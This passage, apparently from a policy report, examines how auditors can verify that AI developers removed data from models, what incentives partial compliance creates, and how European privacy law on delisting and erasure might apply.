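where each L is a model's average loss on that data. If the developer has changed nothing, the fraction is 0, and if the loss has moved as far as retraining would have moved it, the fraction is 1. In an invented example, suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, the retrained reference 3.0 and the unlearned model 2.6. The fraction is then 0.6. It measures the effect of the setting, not the setting itself.

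Weak removals are hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance. Even when the researchers deleted nothing and only trained the original model on 200 new records, the fraction rose to 0.13 for the abstracts and 0.06 for the books. To pass their audit, an unlearned model therefore had to reach at least 0.5 on the forget set and move by no more than 0.2 on the retain set. Its membership AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 10% on retained and unrelated text.

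The retrained references for one of the models passed all these checks on the abstracts, but no tested setting of three common unlearning methods did. One method alternated gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At four of its seven strengths, the average membership score looked like successful forgetting, but perplexity on the retained text had risen at least twelvefold. A checker relying on membership inference alone would have approved settings that badly damaged the model. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and the models were small, so the result doesn't show that these methods always fail.

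Having both versions also helps a checker investigate scope, because the change in loss on each record indicates which records the developer targeted. In tests on retrained models, this change separated deleted records from kept ones with an AUC above 0.99. But a checker who used it to list the deleted records would make many mistakes if deletions were rare. Suppose a test flags 90% of deleted records and 1% of kept ones, and the developer has deleted one record for every 100 it kept. On average, the test flags 0.9 deleted records for every kept record it flags, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of the flags from their two best detectors would be correct at this ratio.

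Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, try to estimate ε, the number in the formal definition of unlearning that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Their auditor runs the developer's own procedures many times. In each run, it divides some of the data into batches, trains a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, and then uses the developer's procedure to unlearn those batches. The auditor then examines the resulting model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning were perfect, the guesses would be no more accurate than chance. The more their accuracy exceeds chance, the higher ε must be.

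With an ε of 0.1, the probability of any outcome can differ from that of the retrained reference by at most about 11%. An ε of 5 allows a factor of 148. For an image classifier, the audit found an ε near zero for a method with a mathematical guarantee and at least 79.5 for gradient ascent. It found 142.5 for a method whose guarantee depends on a condition that this classifier didn't meet. Such an audit is probably most useful for catching guarantees that don't apply.

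A high audit result refutes a claim of thorough removal, but a low result doesn't confirm one. For one method, the researchers set the guaranteed ε as high as 100,000, where the guarantee is worthless, and the audit still returned about zero. Results also don't carry over from one model to another. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's text. For each method without a guarantee, the audit took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is too many to run on a large chatbot.

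### Reading the model's internal activity

A checker can also compare what happens inside the two versions as they process the same material. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, describe a checker that does this without access to the weights. It runs both models on the requested images and on similar retained ones, and looks at four aspects of their internal activity:

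- which units respond most strongly to an image
- the direction of the overall pattern of activity
- which other images produce the most similar patterns
- how closely the image's pattern resembles those of other images of its kind

The checker accepts the removal if at least two of the four have changed more for the requested images than chance would explain. The comparison with retained images matters because any update changes a model's internal activity somewhat. Without that comparison, accuracy fell from 99% to 84% in one set of tests.

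On average, the checker correctly classified 98.9% of models when the request covered a whole class of images and 94.9% when it covered individual images. It rejected over 99% of models that merely imitated unlearning in their answers.

The researchers then held a removal request fixed and carried out only part of it, by retraining without some of the requested images. This comes close to testing whether an outsider can tell which level a developer chose.

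| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The checker distinguishes a token effort from a serious one very well, but is much worse at distinguishing a serious effort from a complete one. For a whole class, acceptance is only about 1.2 times as likely after full removal as after three-quarters removal, so a developer that stopped at three quarters would usually pass. The score behind each verdict also rose with the share of the removal carried out, so a regulator interested in the level would do better to ask for the score.

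All these tests used image classifiers, so they do not show that the checker would work on a language model. The checker also depends on software that accurately reports the activity of the model under test. If the developer runs that software, whoever uses the checker has to trust the developer or find a way to inspect the software too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a different internal test. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each layer of a network to separate forgotten data from retained data. The probe may succeed even if the developer removed the data completely, because a model that never saw a type of image may still represent it distinctively. Like membership inference, the test therefore needs a reference, so the researchers retrain several models without the data and use their probe scores as the target range. A score well above the range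 suggests that the material is still there, and a score well below it suggests that the developer removed more than retraining would have.

### Evidence of removal can expose the requester

Proof that a developer removed someone's data from a model also reveals that the model once contained it. A patient who withdraws records from a medical model may want to keep that private.

Exact removal doesn't solve this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied simple models for which deleting records gives exactly the model that retraining without them would give. An attacker who saw only the new model did no better than chance at identifying the deleted records. An attacker who could compare the old and new models identified them with an AUC of 0.95 when 250 records were deleted at once, and 0.9998 when only one was. Comparing the two models helps an auditor most, but making that comparison public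 also carries the greatest risk of exposing the deleted records.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, look for a way to produce evidence for the auditor without giving it to everyone else. For each answer, the developer compares the probabilities that the two versions give to its tokens:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned).

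G is high for an answer that was likely under the original model but isn't under the unlearned model. If G is high across the forget set and near zero across the retain set, the developer can show that it treated the requested data differently.

The researchers tested eleven unlearning methods on whether the model forgot the requested data, whether it kept the rest, whether G separated the two, and whether outsiders could recognize the forgotten topics from the model's answers. No method passed all four tests on the TOFU benchmark.

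Their remedy has two stages. They first train the unlearned model further until G averages about 6 on the forget set, which makes each token of a forgotten answer roughly 400 times less likely than before. This gives the auditor a clear signal but also helps attackers. With one unlearning method, an attacker's advantage over guessing rose from 0.11 to 0.26, where 0.5 would be perfect. In the second stage, the system screens its answers before users see them and discards those with a high G. After that, the attacker's advantage was between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods.

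In the second stage, the original model drafts the answers and the unlearned model only checks them. The developer can therefore show an auditor strong evidence of unlearning while its service runs on weights that still contain the material, so a person who asked for removal gets only suppression. Performance on retained material can also suffer. On MUSE-News, it fell on average from 0.57 to 0.38 because the articles to forget and the articles to keep had so much in common.

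Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights of either version might be able to use the gap to extract the deleted data. The weights and the auditor's access to them therefore have to stay confidential, so a developer that publishes its weights can't use this approach safely. An auditor could probably publish an overall score safely, but scores for individual records would reveal who had asked for deletion.

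### What weights and training records can prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot prove from the weights alone that a record was deleted. At each step of training, software calculates a change to the weights for each example in a small batch, then applies the average. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A developer could therefore arrive at practically the same weights with or without a particular record.

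A training log doesn't necessarily show whether a model learned from a particular record. The log lists saved versions of the model and the batch used at each step, and a verifier checks it by repeating some steps and comparing the results. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier has to tolerate a small error. Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer could replace the batches containing an unwanted record in the log with other batches that had nearly the same effect. The forged log would then describe a training run without the record, although the model had learned from it. They concluded that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

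*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) extended the idea to accusations based on membership inference. A developer accused of training on a record could answer with a forged log.

Later researchers found the forgeries less convincing. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps to measure how much the results varied without forgery. Known forging methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who set the tolerance close to this normal variation would catch them. Baluta and colleagues had argued that a verifier should accept no error at all, but Suliman and colleagues object that this is unrealistic when the original hardware and software are no longer available.

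Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends on how well the developer prepared. Abdullah's replay of a recorded training run reproduced every weight exactly, so a verifier could insist on zero error from a developer that keeps such records. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a theoretical limit on the share of possible data that could be used in a forgery, and this limit shrinks as the verifier tolerates less error. These results make a log better evidence than Thudi and colleagues feared, if the verifier is strict and has the resources to repeat the steps, but they don't overturn the original argument about weights.

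An algorithm is easier to audit when exact formulas determine the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues processed 2,400 deletion requests on such models, and the result matched full retraining every time, apart from rounding errors. An auditor with the data could recompute the model and compare the two. However, the version that used formulas throughout classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test, so this method can't yet produce a useful model.

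A developer's files may be the most valuable records for telling which level was chosen, because they contain the retain weight, the number of unlearning steps, the filter's threshold and the steering strength. An auditor who can read them doesn't have to infer the setting from its effects, but does need to confirm that the service uses those files. Inspecting the model's weights doesn't help with settings that lie outside them, such as GUARD-IT's steering strength.

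Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustErase*, describe a system in which a trusted authority can confirm a setting from the released weights. The developer prepares several configurations in advance, each of which makes an image classifier forget something different. All of them share two matrices of added weights, B and A, and each configuration k has its own secret matrix, C_k, between them. The change to the model is then B·C_k·A. Before release, the developer splits C_k in two and merges the halves into the matrices it publishes, B′ and A′, so that the public can't see which configuration it chose. An authority that holds the private B and A can recover the secret matrix by calculating

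Ĉ = B⁺ B′ A′ A⁺,

where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix multiplication as far as possible. If Ĉ matches the C_k that the developer claims to have used, the release contains that configuration.

Hendrix and colleagues worked with small image models, but in principle a developer could prepare a strict and a mild version of a restriction in the same way and let an authority confirm which one it had released in each country. A match would identify the configuration but not show how well it forgets, so the authority would also have to test the model's behavior.

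### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Developers are reluctant to show their weights to anyone, but a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to claims about a trained language model.

The auditor first decides what to measure, such as the model's loss, and what range of values is acceptable. The developer then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test passages only after this, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the committed model on the passages and produces a proof of the resulting loss, which the auditor checks.

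If a publisher and a developer agreed on one of Yao's target bands, the developer could use such a proof to show that passages from a book fell inside it, without disclosing any of the model's weights.

Generating a proof takes a moderate amount of computing time. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in less than half a second. They calculated these estimates by adding up measurements of separate components on one graphics processor. At that speed, a proof covering a 130,000-token novel would take about nine hours for the 13-billion-weight model, though an auditor could sample passages instead.

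Such a proof establishes the model's loss on the chosen passages, but not how the model was trained. Cryptography makes the measurement trustworthy, but loss describes only the model's outputs, so it can't show that the material is gone from the weights. The proof also doesn't show that the developer serves customers with the committed model. Other systems can prove that a particular answer came from a committed model, but somebody would have to request those proofs while the service was running. A filter or steering procedure added afterward would need its own proof.

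Proving the training itself would be more informative but takes far too long. Kaizen, an earlier system Liang and colleagues use for comparison, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about ten days, and a large language model has thousands of times as many weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning with defenses against two known ways of forging training batches. Such proofs would address Thudi and colleagues' argument most directly, because they show that the developer ran a stated algorithm.

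Other methods need less computation but require more trust. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compares them for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. One is hardware attestation, in which a protected area of a processor issues a signed report that it has loaded the expected unlearning program. This adds little delay, but it doesn't guarantee that the program ran to the end without interference, and most protected areas have too little memory for a large model.

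Another option is a shared ledger, on which the parties record each deletion request, the algorithm, its main settings and a digital fingerprint of the resulting model. If the developer later changes the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the recorded one, so an auditor will know that the old test results may not apply. A ledger would suit disputes about duration, where the usual worry is that a restriction will lapse unnoticed. The developer can still record a false setting, although it can't secretly change the entry later.

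## What incentives does an adjustable level create?

A developer that can choose its compliance level has a reason to choose the cheapest one. That level depends on the cost of removal and how likely anyone is to notice a shortfall, and it is often between ignoring a request and carrying it out in full.

### A developer's cheapest choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A developer picks a compliance level c between 0, where it ignores the request, and 1, where it carries it out in full. Compliance costs it 10c² in lost quality and work. Because of the square, each step costs more than the one before: going from 0 to 0.2 costs 0.4, while going from 0.8 to 1 costs 3.6. The developer also expects a penalty of 20d(1 − c), where d is the chance that somebody detects the shortfall and 1 − c is the size of the shortfall. Its total cost is

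T(c) = 10c² + 20d(1 − c).

The cheapest level of compliance equals the chance of detection, because the slope of T, 20c − 20d, is zero when c = d. Below that level, a little more compliance saves more in penalties than it costs, and above it, a little more costs more than it saves.

| Chance of detection (d) | Cheapest level (c) | Cost of compliance | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
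| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Full compliance would cost 10 in both cases, so neither developer fully complies. Their expected penalties are also the same, because one has a small chance of paying for a large shortfall and the other has a large chance of paying for a small one. A regulator therefore can't judge compliance by the fines it collects.

If the maximum penalty is F instead of 20, the cheapest level is Fd/20, or 1 if that figure is higher than 1.

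| Maximum penalty (F) | Level when d = 0.2 | Level when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but when detection is rare the penalty has to be very large. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, report that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. If d were 0.013, the maximum penalty would have to be about 1,540 to make full compliance the cheapest choice. The comparison is rough, since some of the companies investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, and many shortfalls are never investigated.

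Small shortfalls are also harder to detect than large ones. Suppose the chance of detection is d(1 − c) instead of d. The cheapest level is then 2d/(1 + 2d). When d is 0.2, the level rises from 0.2 to 0.29, because a little compliance now reduces both the penalty and the chance of paying it. When d is 0.8, the level falls from 0.8 to 0.62. No penalty is large enough to make full compliance the cheapest choice, because a very small shortfall is almost impossible to detect.

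### When the auditor can respond

A regulator can also decide how hard to look. Lin and colleagues model this as a game between a developer and an auditor. The developer picks ε, the number from the formal definition of unlearning, where 0 means complete removal and a higher value means weaker removal. Unlearning reduces the quality of its model by Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that it has to delete and G is a constant for the model. The auditor picks m, the number of tests. A single test misses the remaining traces with a probability of about e^(−ε), and the developer fails if any test finds them. Its chance of failing is therefore

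1 − e^(−mε).

With five tests, a developer that chose an ε of 0.1 would fail 39% of the time, and one that chose an ε of 1 would fail 99% of the time. A developer that fails pays a fine and has to reduce ε to a minimum standard.

More tests and higher fines both strengthen removal, but with diminishing returns, because the loss of quality grows steeply as ε approaches zero. In simulations based on a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, most of the benefit came from raising the fine to about twice the cost of a test.

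The game also suggests that developers remove data less thoroughly when they receive more requests, because each improvement in removal then does more damage to the model. Weak removal is easier to detect, so the auditor may run fewer tests and still catch more failures. For a fine equal to the cost of 20 tests and the study's other settings, the formulas give an increase in ε from about 0.14 to 0.17 when the share of data to delete rises from 5% to 15%. The auditor's average number of tests falls from about 7.4 to 7.2, while the developer's chance of failing rises from 64% to 71%.

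Testing falls only slightly, and only when fines are high and requests are numerous. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China, which has steep fines and in 2025 reduced how often companies must audit their handling of personal data. Some EU countries, with milder enforcement, have increased audits. China and these countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the theory.

The game also penalizes developers that comply. The simulations require an ε of 0.1, but with about seven tests, a developer that met this standard exactly would still fail roughly half the time. A real audit would need to allow for the traces that the standard permits.

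Lin and colleagues compare secret testing plans with announced ones. They prove that the auditor always does better by its own measure if it announces the number of tests in advance, because it can then take the developer's reaction into account. But this measure counts fines as income. An auditor that cares enough about income and costs will announce fewer tests, and the developer will remove less. A more cost-effective audit can therefore be worse for requesters.

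### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In both models the auditor reports honestly. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason not to, and an experiment with factories in India shows how much this can matter.

In the state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay themselves. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants over two years and picked about half of them at random for the new system, which had four parts:

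- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had engineers repeat some of the readings there too. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

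The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, which suggests that the incentives caused the drop, rather than better selection of auditors.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up. An AI developer that expected penalties only for gross failures might likewise fix its worst leaks and leave the rest.

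The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the experiment had no separate control group for it. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment.

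A regulator could organize audits of AI developers the same way, with a shared fund, random assignment and repeat tests. Repeat tests of a chatbot's leak rate would be fairly easy if the developer kept the audited version available. Claims about what remains in the weights would be harder to recheck, because each auditor would need confidential access. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organizations can audit a large language model from the inside.

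### Rewarding what outsiders can measure

Even an honest auditor can report only what it can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which some tasks are hard to measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, workers shift their attention to those and neglect the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

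Removal requests create a similar problem, because leaks are much easier to measure than what remains in the weights. If penalties depend on leaks, a filter earns the developer as much credit as unlearning and probably costs less. Doubling the penalty would then increase suppression but not removal, and could even reduce removal if the same engineers do both jobs. A developer could also tune its filter to the auditor's prompts, as the teacher prepared her students for one particular test.

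Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it, and that sometimes a fixed wage is best. A fixed wage would work for a teacher who cares about teaching well, but a developer gains little from unlearning a book and might do nothing without the threat of a penalty.

They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the measurable tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A court or regulator could similarly make suppression and removal separate duties, enforcing suppression with a limit on the leak rate and removal by inspecting the developer's training records. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a study of unlearning and privacy law, recommends that orders relying on filters make clear that a filter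 fulfills a duty to control outputs but not a duty to delete data.

### Removing too much

A developer that pays for all the harm from leaks but only part of the harm from blocking lawful answers has a reason to block too much. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot's filter, a stricter threshold stopped 250 more passages from the novel each day but also blocked 1,881 more harmless answers. Suppose each leaked passage does $1 of harm and costs the developer $1 in penalties, while each wrongly blocked answer costs it 10 cents in lost business. The developer will choose the stricter filter, which saves it $250 a day and costs it about $188. But if each blocked answer also costs the user 10 cents in wasted time, the total cost is about $376 a day, more than the $250 of harm the filter prevents.

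Uncertainty adds to the problem because the same settings can remove different amounts on different runs. A cautious developer that is penalized only for falling short will therefore aim well beyond the required level.

Too much removal can also hurt the person who asked for it. Marino and colleagues note that a model that has forgotten a record too thoroughly may perform suspiciously badly on it, revealing that the record was in the training data. They also warn that people may send fake deletion requests. A developer that risks a penalty only when it refuses has little reason to check whether a request is genuine, and the same problem arises with faulty copyright notices.

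The obvious answer is to penalize errors in both directions, as Yao's target band does during training, but someone would have to count the wrongly blocked answers. Requesters have no reason to do this, and users may not realize that a filter caused a refusal, so a regulator or auditor would have to include harmless prompts in its tests and limit the share that the developer may block.

### When a new model resets the level

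A promise about one model loses value when the developer replaces that model. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and each one starts without the restriction. If a publisher needs four months to test the model, complain and get the level back to 0.8, the restriction applies for only two months out of every six, and the average level is about 0.27. A publisher that expects this will give up less in return for the promise, and the developer will have less reason to invest in a lasting solution.

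A similar problem arises when a developer has used the original model to build others. Hutson and colleagues argue that deletion orders should also cover these derived models, and that the developer should have to list them and repair or retrain each one. They regard unlearning as a continuing duty.

Full removal is also cheapest when the developer is training a new model anyway, because leaving out a book then adds little work beyond finding the copies. A publisher could reasonably accept suppression in the current model in exchange for exclusion from the next, but it would still need a way to check the new training data for copies and reprints.

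### Requesters with more bargaining power

Equally good claims can get very different levels of compliance. In the illustration, a novelist with an ordinary chatbot account might have a 0.2 chance of detecting a shortfall, while a large publisher that can run thousands of prompts might have a 0.8 chance. The publisher would then get four times the level of compliance. It can also afford to sue, which raises the expected penalty further.

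A court order can give the requester much more bargaining power. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) examines orders to delete whole models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) introduced this remedy in 2019 in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had misused Facebook data. A private plaintiff who wins such an order can agree not to enforce it in return for money. If the model is worth $100 million to the developer and its deletion is worth $1 million to the plaintiff, any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

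Wilf-Townsend considers this reasonable when the model owes most of its value to the plaintiff's data. But the plaintiff can demand a price based on the value of the whole model even if the data contributed almost nothing, and regardless of the harm suffered, which economists call holdup. Courts wouldn't need precise valuations to recognize it. For example, nobody can say exactly how much John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* added to the value of OpenAI's GPT-4, if it was in the training data at all, but the share was clearly tiny.

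### Should compliance be a matter of degree?

One argument for adjustable levels is that full removal can damage lawful uses of a model, as the unlearning experiments showed. Another is that a court may grant a limited remedy where it would refuse an extreme one. The FTC's orders have required companies to delete any model that came "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend points out that under this rule OpenAI could lose its main models over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post, and that a company facing such a risk might never build a useful model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2026) also concludes that model deletion is often inappropriate.

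A judge who can only order a valuable model deleted or do nothing may well do nothing. Wilf-Townsend would have judges consider how much of the model's value came from the data, how culpable the developer was, whom deletion would hurt and whether a narrower remedy would work. Hutson and colleagues also want remedies to match the harm, with filters and targeted unlearning for lesser violations and model deletion for the most serious.

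The illustration suggests that the effect of penalties depends on the probability of detection, d. If the developer has to pay the full 20 for any detected shortfall, however small, partial compliance brings it no benefit. It therefore compares an expected penalty of 20d for doing nothing with a cost of 10 for complying fully.

| Chance of detection | Level with a graded penalty | Level with an all-or-nothing penalty |
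|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

A graded penalty achieves more when a shortfall is unlikely to be detected, so it probably suits most private complainants, who have little chance of detecting one. An all-or-nothing penalty achieves more when detection is likely, so it makes more sense when an auditor has good access to the model and its records.

The main objection is that some rights should not be open to bargaining. Wilf-Townsend notes that public enforcers may consider it illegitimate to negotiate over a deletion order, because the company would be paying the government for permission to keep profiting from lawbreaking. An enforcer also doesn't know how much deletion is worth to each victim, whereas private plaintiffs can decide that for themselves. If the level of compliance depends on who can check it, people without the money or expertise to do so get less of a right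 that the law gives to everyone.

Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by setting a minimum level for everyone and allowing negotiation only above it. The right minimum depends on how the harm changes with the number of leaks. If a chatbot recites a song 95% less often, the publisher's losses from recitation probably fall by a similar proportion. But the same reduction would do little to protect a woman if the chatbot still gave out her home address in 5% of its answers, because a stalker who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it, assuming that each answer is independent. Hutson and colleagues similarly think unlearning may be too uncertain to rely on alone for images of child sexual abuse.

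## What has privacy law accepted as enough?

European courts have accepted a limited remedy for search engines. Google must hide certain links from certain searches in certain countries, while the information itself stays online. Neither courts nor regulators have settled how fully a developer must erase someone's data from an AI model. The search cases are the closest precedent, and OpenAI already weighs similar factors when people ask it to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers.

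### Hiding the link but keeping the page

In 2010, Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing an auction of property to recover his social security debts. He had resolved the matter years earlier. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop showing them. The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully on a ministry's orders, but upheld the complaint against Google.

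In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a search engine has its own duty to protect people's data, even if the page it links to is lawful and stays online. The court reasoned that a search for someone's name gathers scattered information into a profile, which can intrude on privacy more than any single page does.

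The remedy is delisting, which removes a link from the results of searches for a person's name. It is narrow, since someone who searches for the auction instead of the man's name can still find the notice.

The CJEU set out a balancing test for deciding whether a person is entitled to delisting. The person's rights normally outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The person doesn't have to show that the link caused harm. The result can be different if the person has a role in public life. It also depends on how sensitive the information is and how much time has passed, because information that was relevant when a newspaper published it can stop being relevant. The notices about Costeja González were 16 years old by the time of the judgment.

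### How Google applies the test

By February 2025, the latest date in Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people had asked Google to delist 6.81 million web addresses in about 1.73 million requests. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had decided on. Polskie Radio reports that Poles sent nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 in 2024, and that Google approves about half.

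Google's staff review each delisting request individually. They delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions because it was old and of little public interest. They refused to delist any of 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. Some of those pages included details of the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already revealed in a book.

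Google's delisting rate also varies by website. It has delisted 86% of the URLs people have reported from one French telephone directory, but only 34% of those from YouTube. This is probably because the public seldom has much interest in a private person's directory entry, whereas a video may be journalism or something the requester chose to publish.

Google's overall approval rate for removal requests doesn't measure how well it complies, because Google complies fully by refusing a request when the public's interest outweighs the requester's. An outsider would have to review a sample of decisions to find out whether Google weighs these interests correctly.

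A company can also violate privacy law through the way it answers requests. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, a court in Milan ordered Google to overhaul its process after finding that its replies were too standardized and automated to satisfy the GDPR. An AI developer that answers every request with the same form letter could face a similar challenge.

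### How far a delisting must reach

In May 2015, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to apply every successful removal request to all versions of its search engine worldwide. Google had been removing links only from its sites for EU countries, so a user in Paris could still find them on google.com. After the CNIL's deadline passed, Google offered to add geoblocking, which would hide the links from anyone searching from the requester's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

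The CJEU ruled on the dispute in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The table shows what each position would mean for a requester living in France when other people search for the requester's name on google.com.

| Location of the searcher | EU sites only | EU sites plus geoblocking | The CNIL's demand | The court's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Link shown | Link hidden | Link hidden | Link hidden |
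| Germany | Link shown | Link shown | Link hidden | Link hidden |
| Canada | Link shown | Link shown | Link hidden | Link shown |

The judges agreed with the CNIL that worldwide delisting would protect people best and that EU lawmakers could require it, but found that lawmakers had not done so. Many countries don't recognize a right to delisting, and those that do may balance privacy against access to information differently. The GDPR sets out how to strike that balance within the EU and how national authorities should cooperate on it, but has no such rules for delisting outside the EU.

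Within the EU, the CJEU saw good reason to extend removal beyond the requester's own country, because the GDPR applies directly in every member state and aims to give people the same level of protection throughout. The court acknowledged that the public's interest in a piece of information can differ even between member states, but left national authorities to resolve those differences together.

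The ruling also allows some leeway in how well Google's measures must work. They must prevent people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Google might therefore still be complying even if a determined user reaches the links by hiding their location.

The judges said that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide delisting, so a national authority or court can still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards. A case note, *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*, argues that this leaves the door to such orders "wide open". The CNIL had not done that weighing, and France's highest administrative court annulled its penalty in 2020. Google now removes links from all its European results and uses location signals to block them in the requester's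 country.

A chatbot developer could probably rely on the same reasoning to limit an output filter to users in the EU. Removal from the weights is harder to confine to one region, because retraining a model without someone's data changes its answers for users everywhere, unless the developer keeps a second model for the rest of the world.

### What Article 17 requires of a model

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. For example, the company may no longer need the data or may have used it unlawfully. The person may also have withdrawn consent, or objected to the use when the company has no overriding reason to continue. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

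Article 17 of the GDPR, which covers the right to erasure, doesn't define erasure. If a company has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other companies using the data about the request. In deciding what steps to take, it may consider the available technology and the cost. The article makes no such allowance for the erasure itself, which supports the view that expense doesn't excuse a developer from full removal.

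That argument only matters if a model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. On this view, a developer could fully comply through suppression, as long as it also dealt with the training files.

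The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position in Opinion 28/2024, issued that December. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the data from the model, and that users could obtain it through their prompts, intentionally or not. Authorities have to judge this case by case, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use to get the data.

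Under this test, a developer might not have to match a model retrained without the data. If unlearning made both risks insignificant, the GDPR would no longer apply to the weights, even if traces of the data remained. But the EDPB gave no figure for an insignificant risk, and a low rate can still mean many leaks. A chatbot that gave a million answers a day and revealed personal data in one out of every 10,000 would leak data about 100 times a day.

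The EDPB also suggested that developers let people report personal data that a model has memorized, so that the developers can consider unlearning it. The EDPB therefore treats unlearning as a useful safeguard, but it didn't say that unlearning satisfies Article 17.

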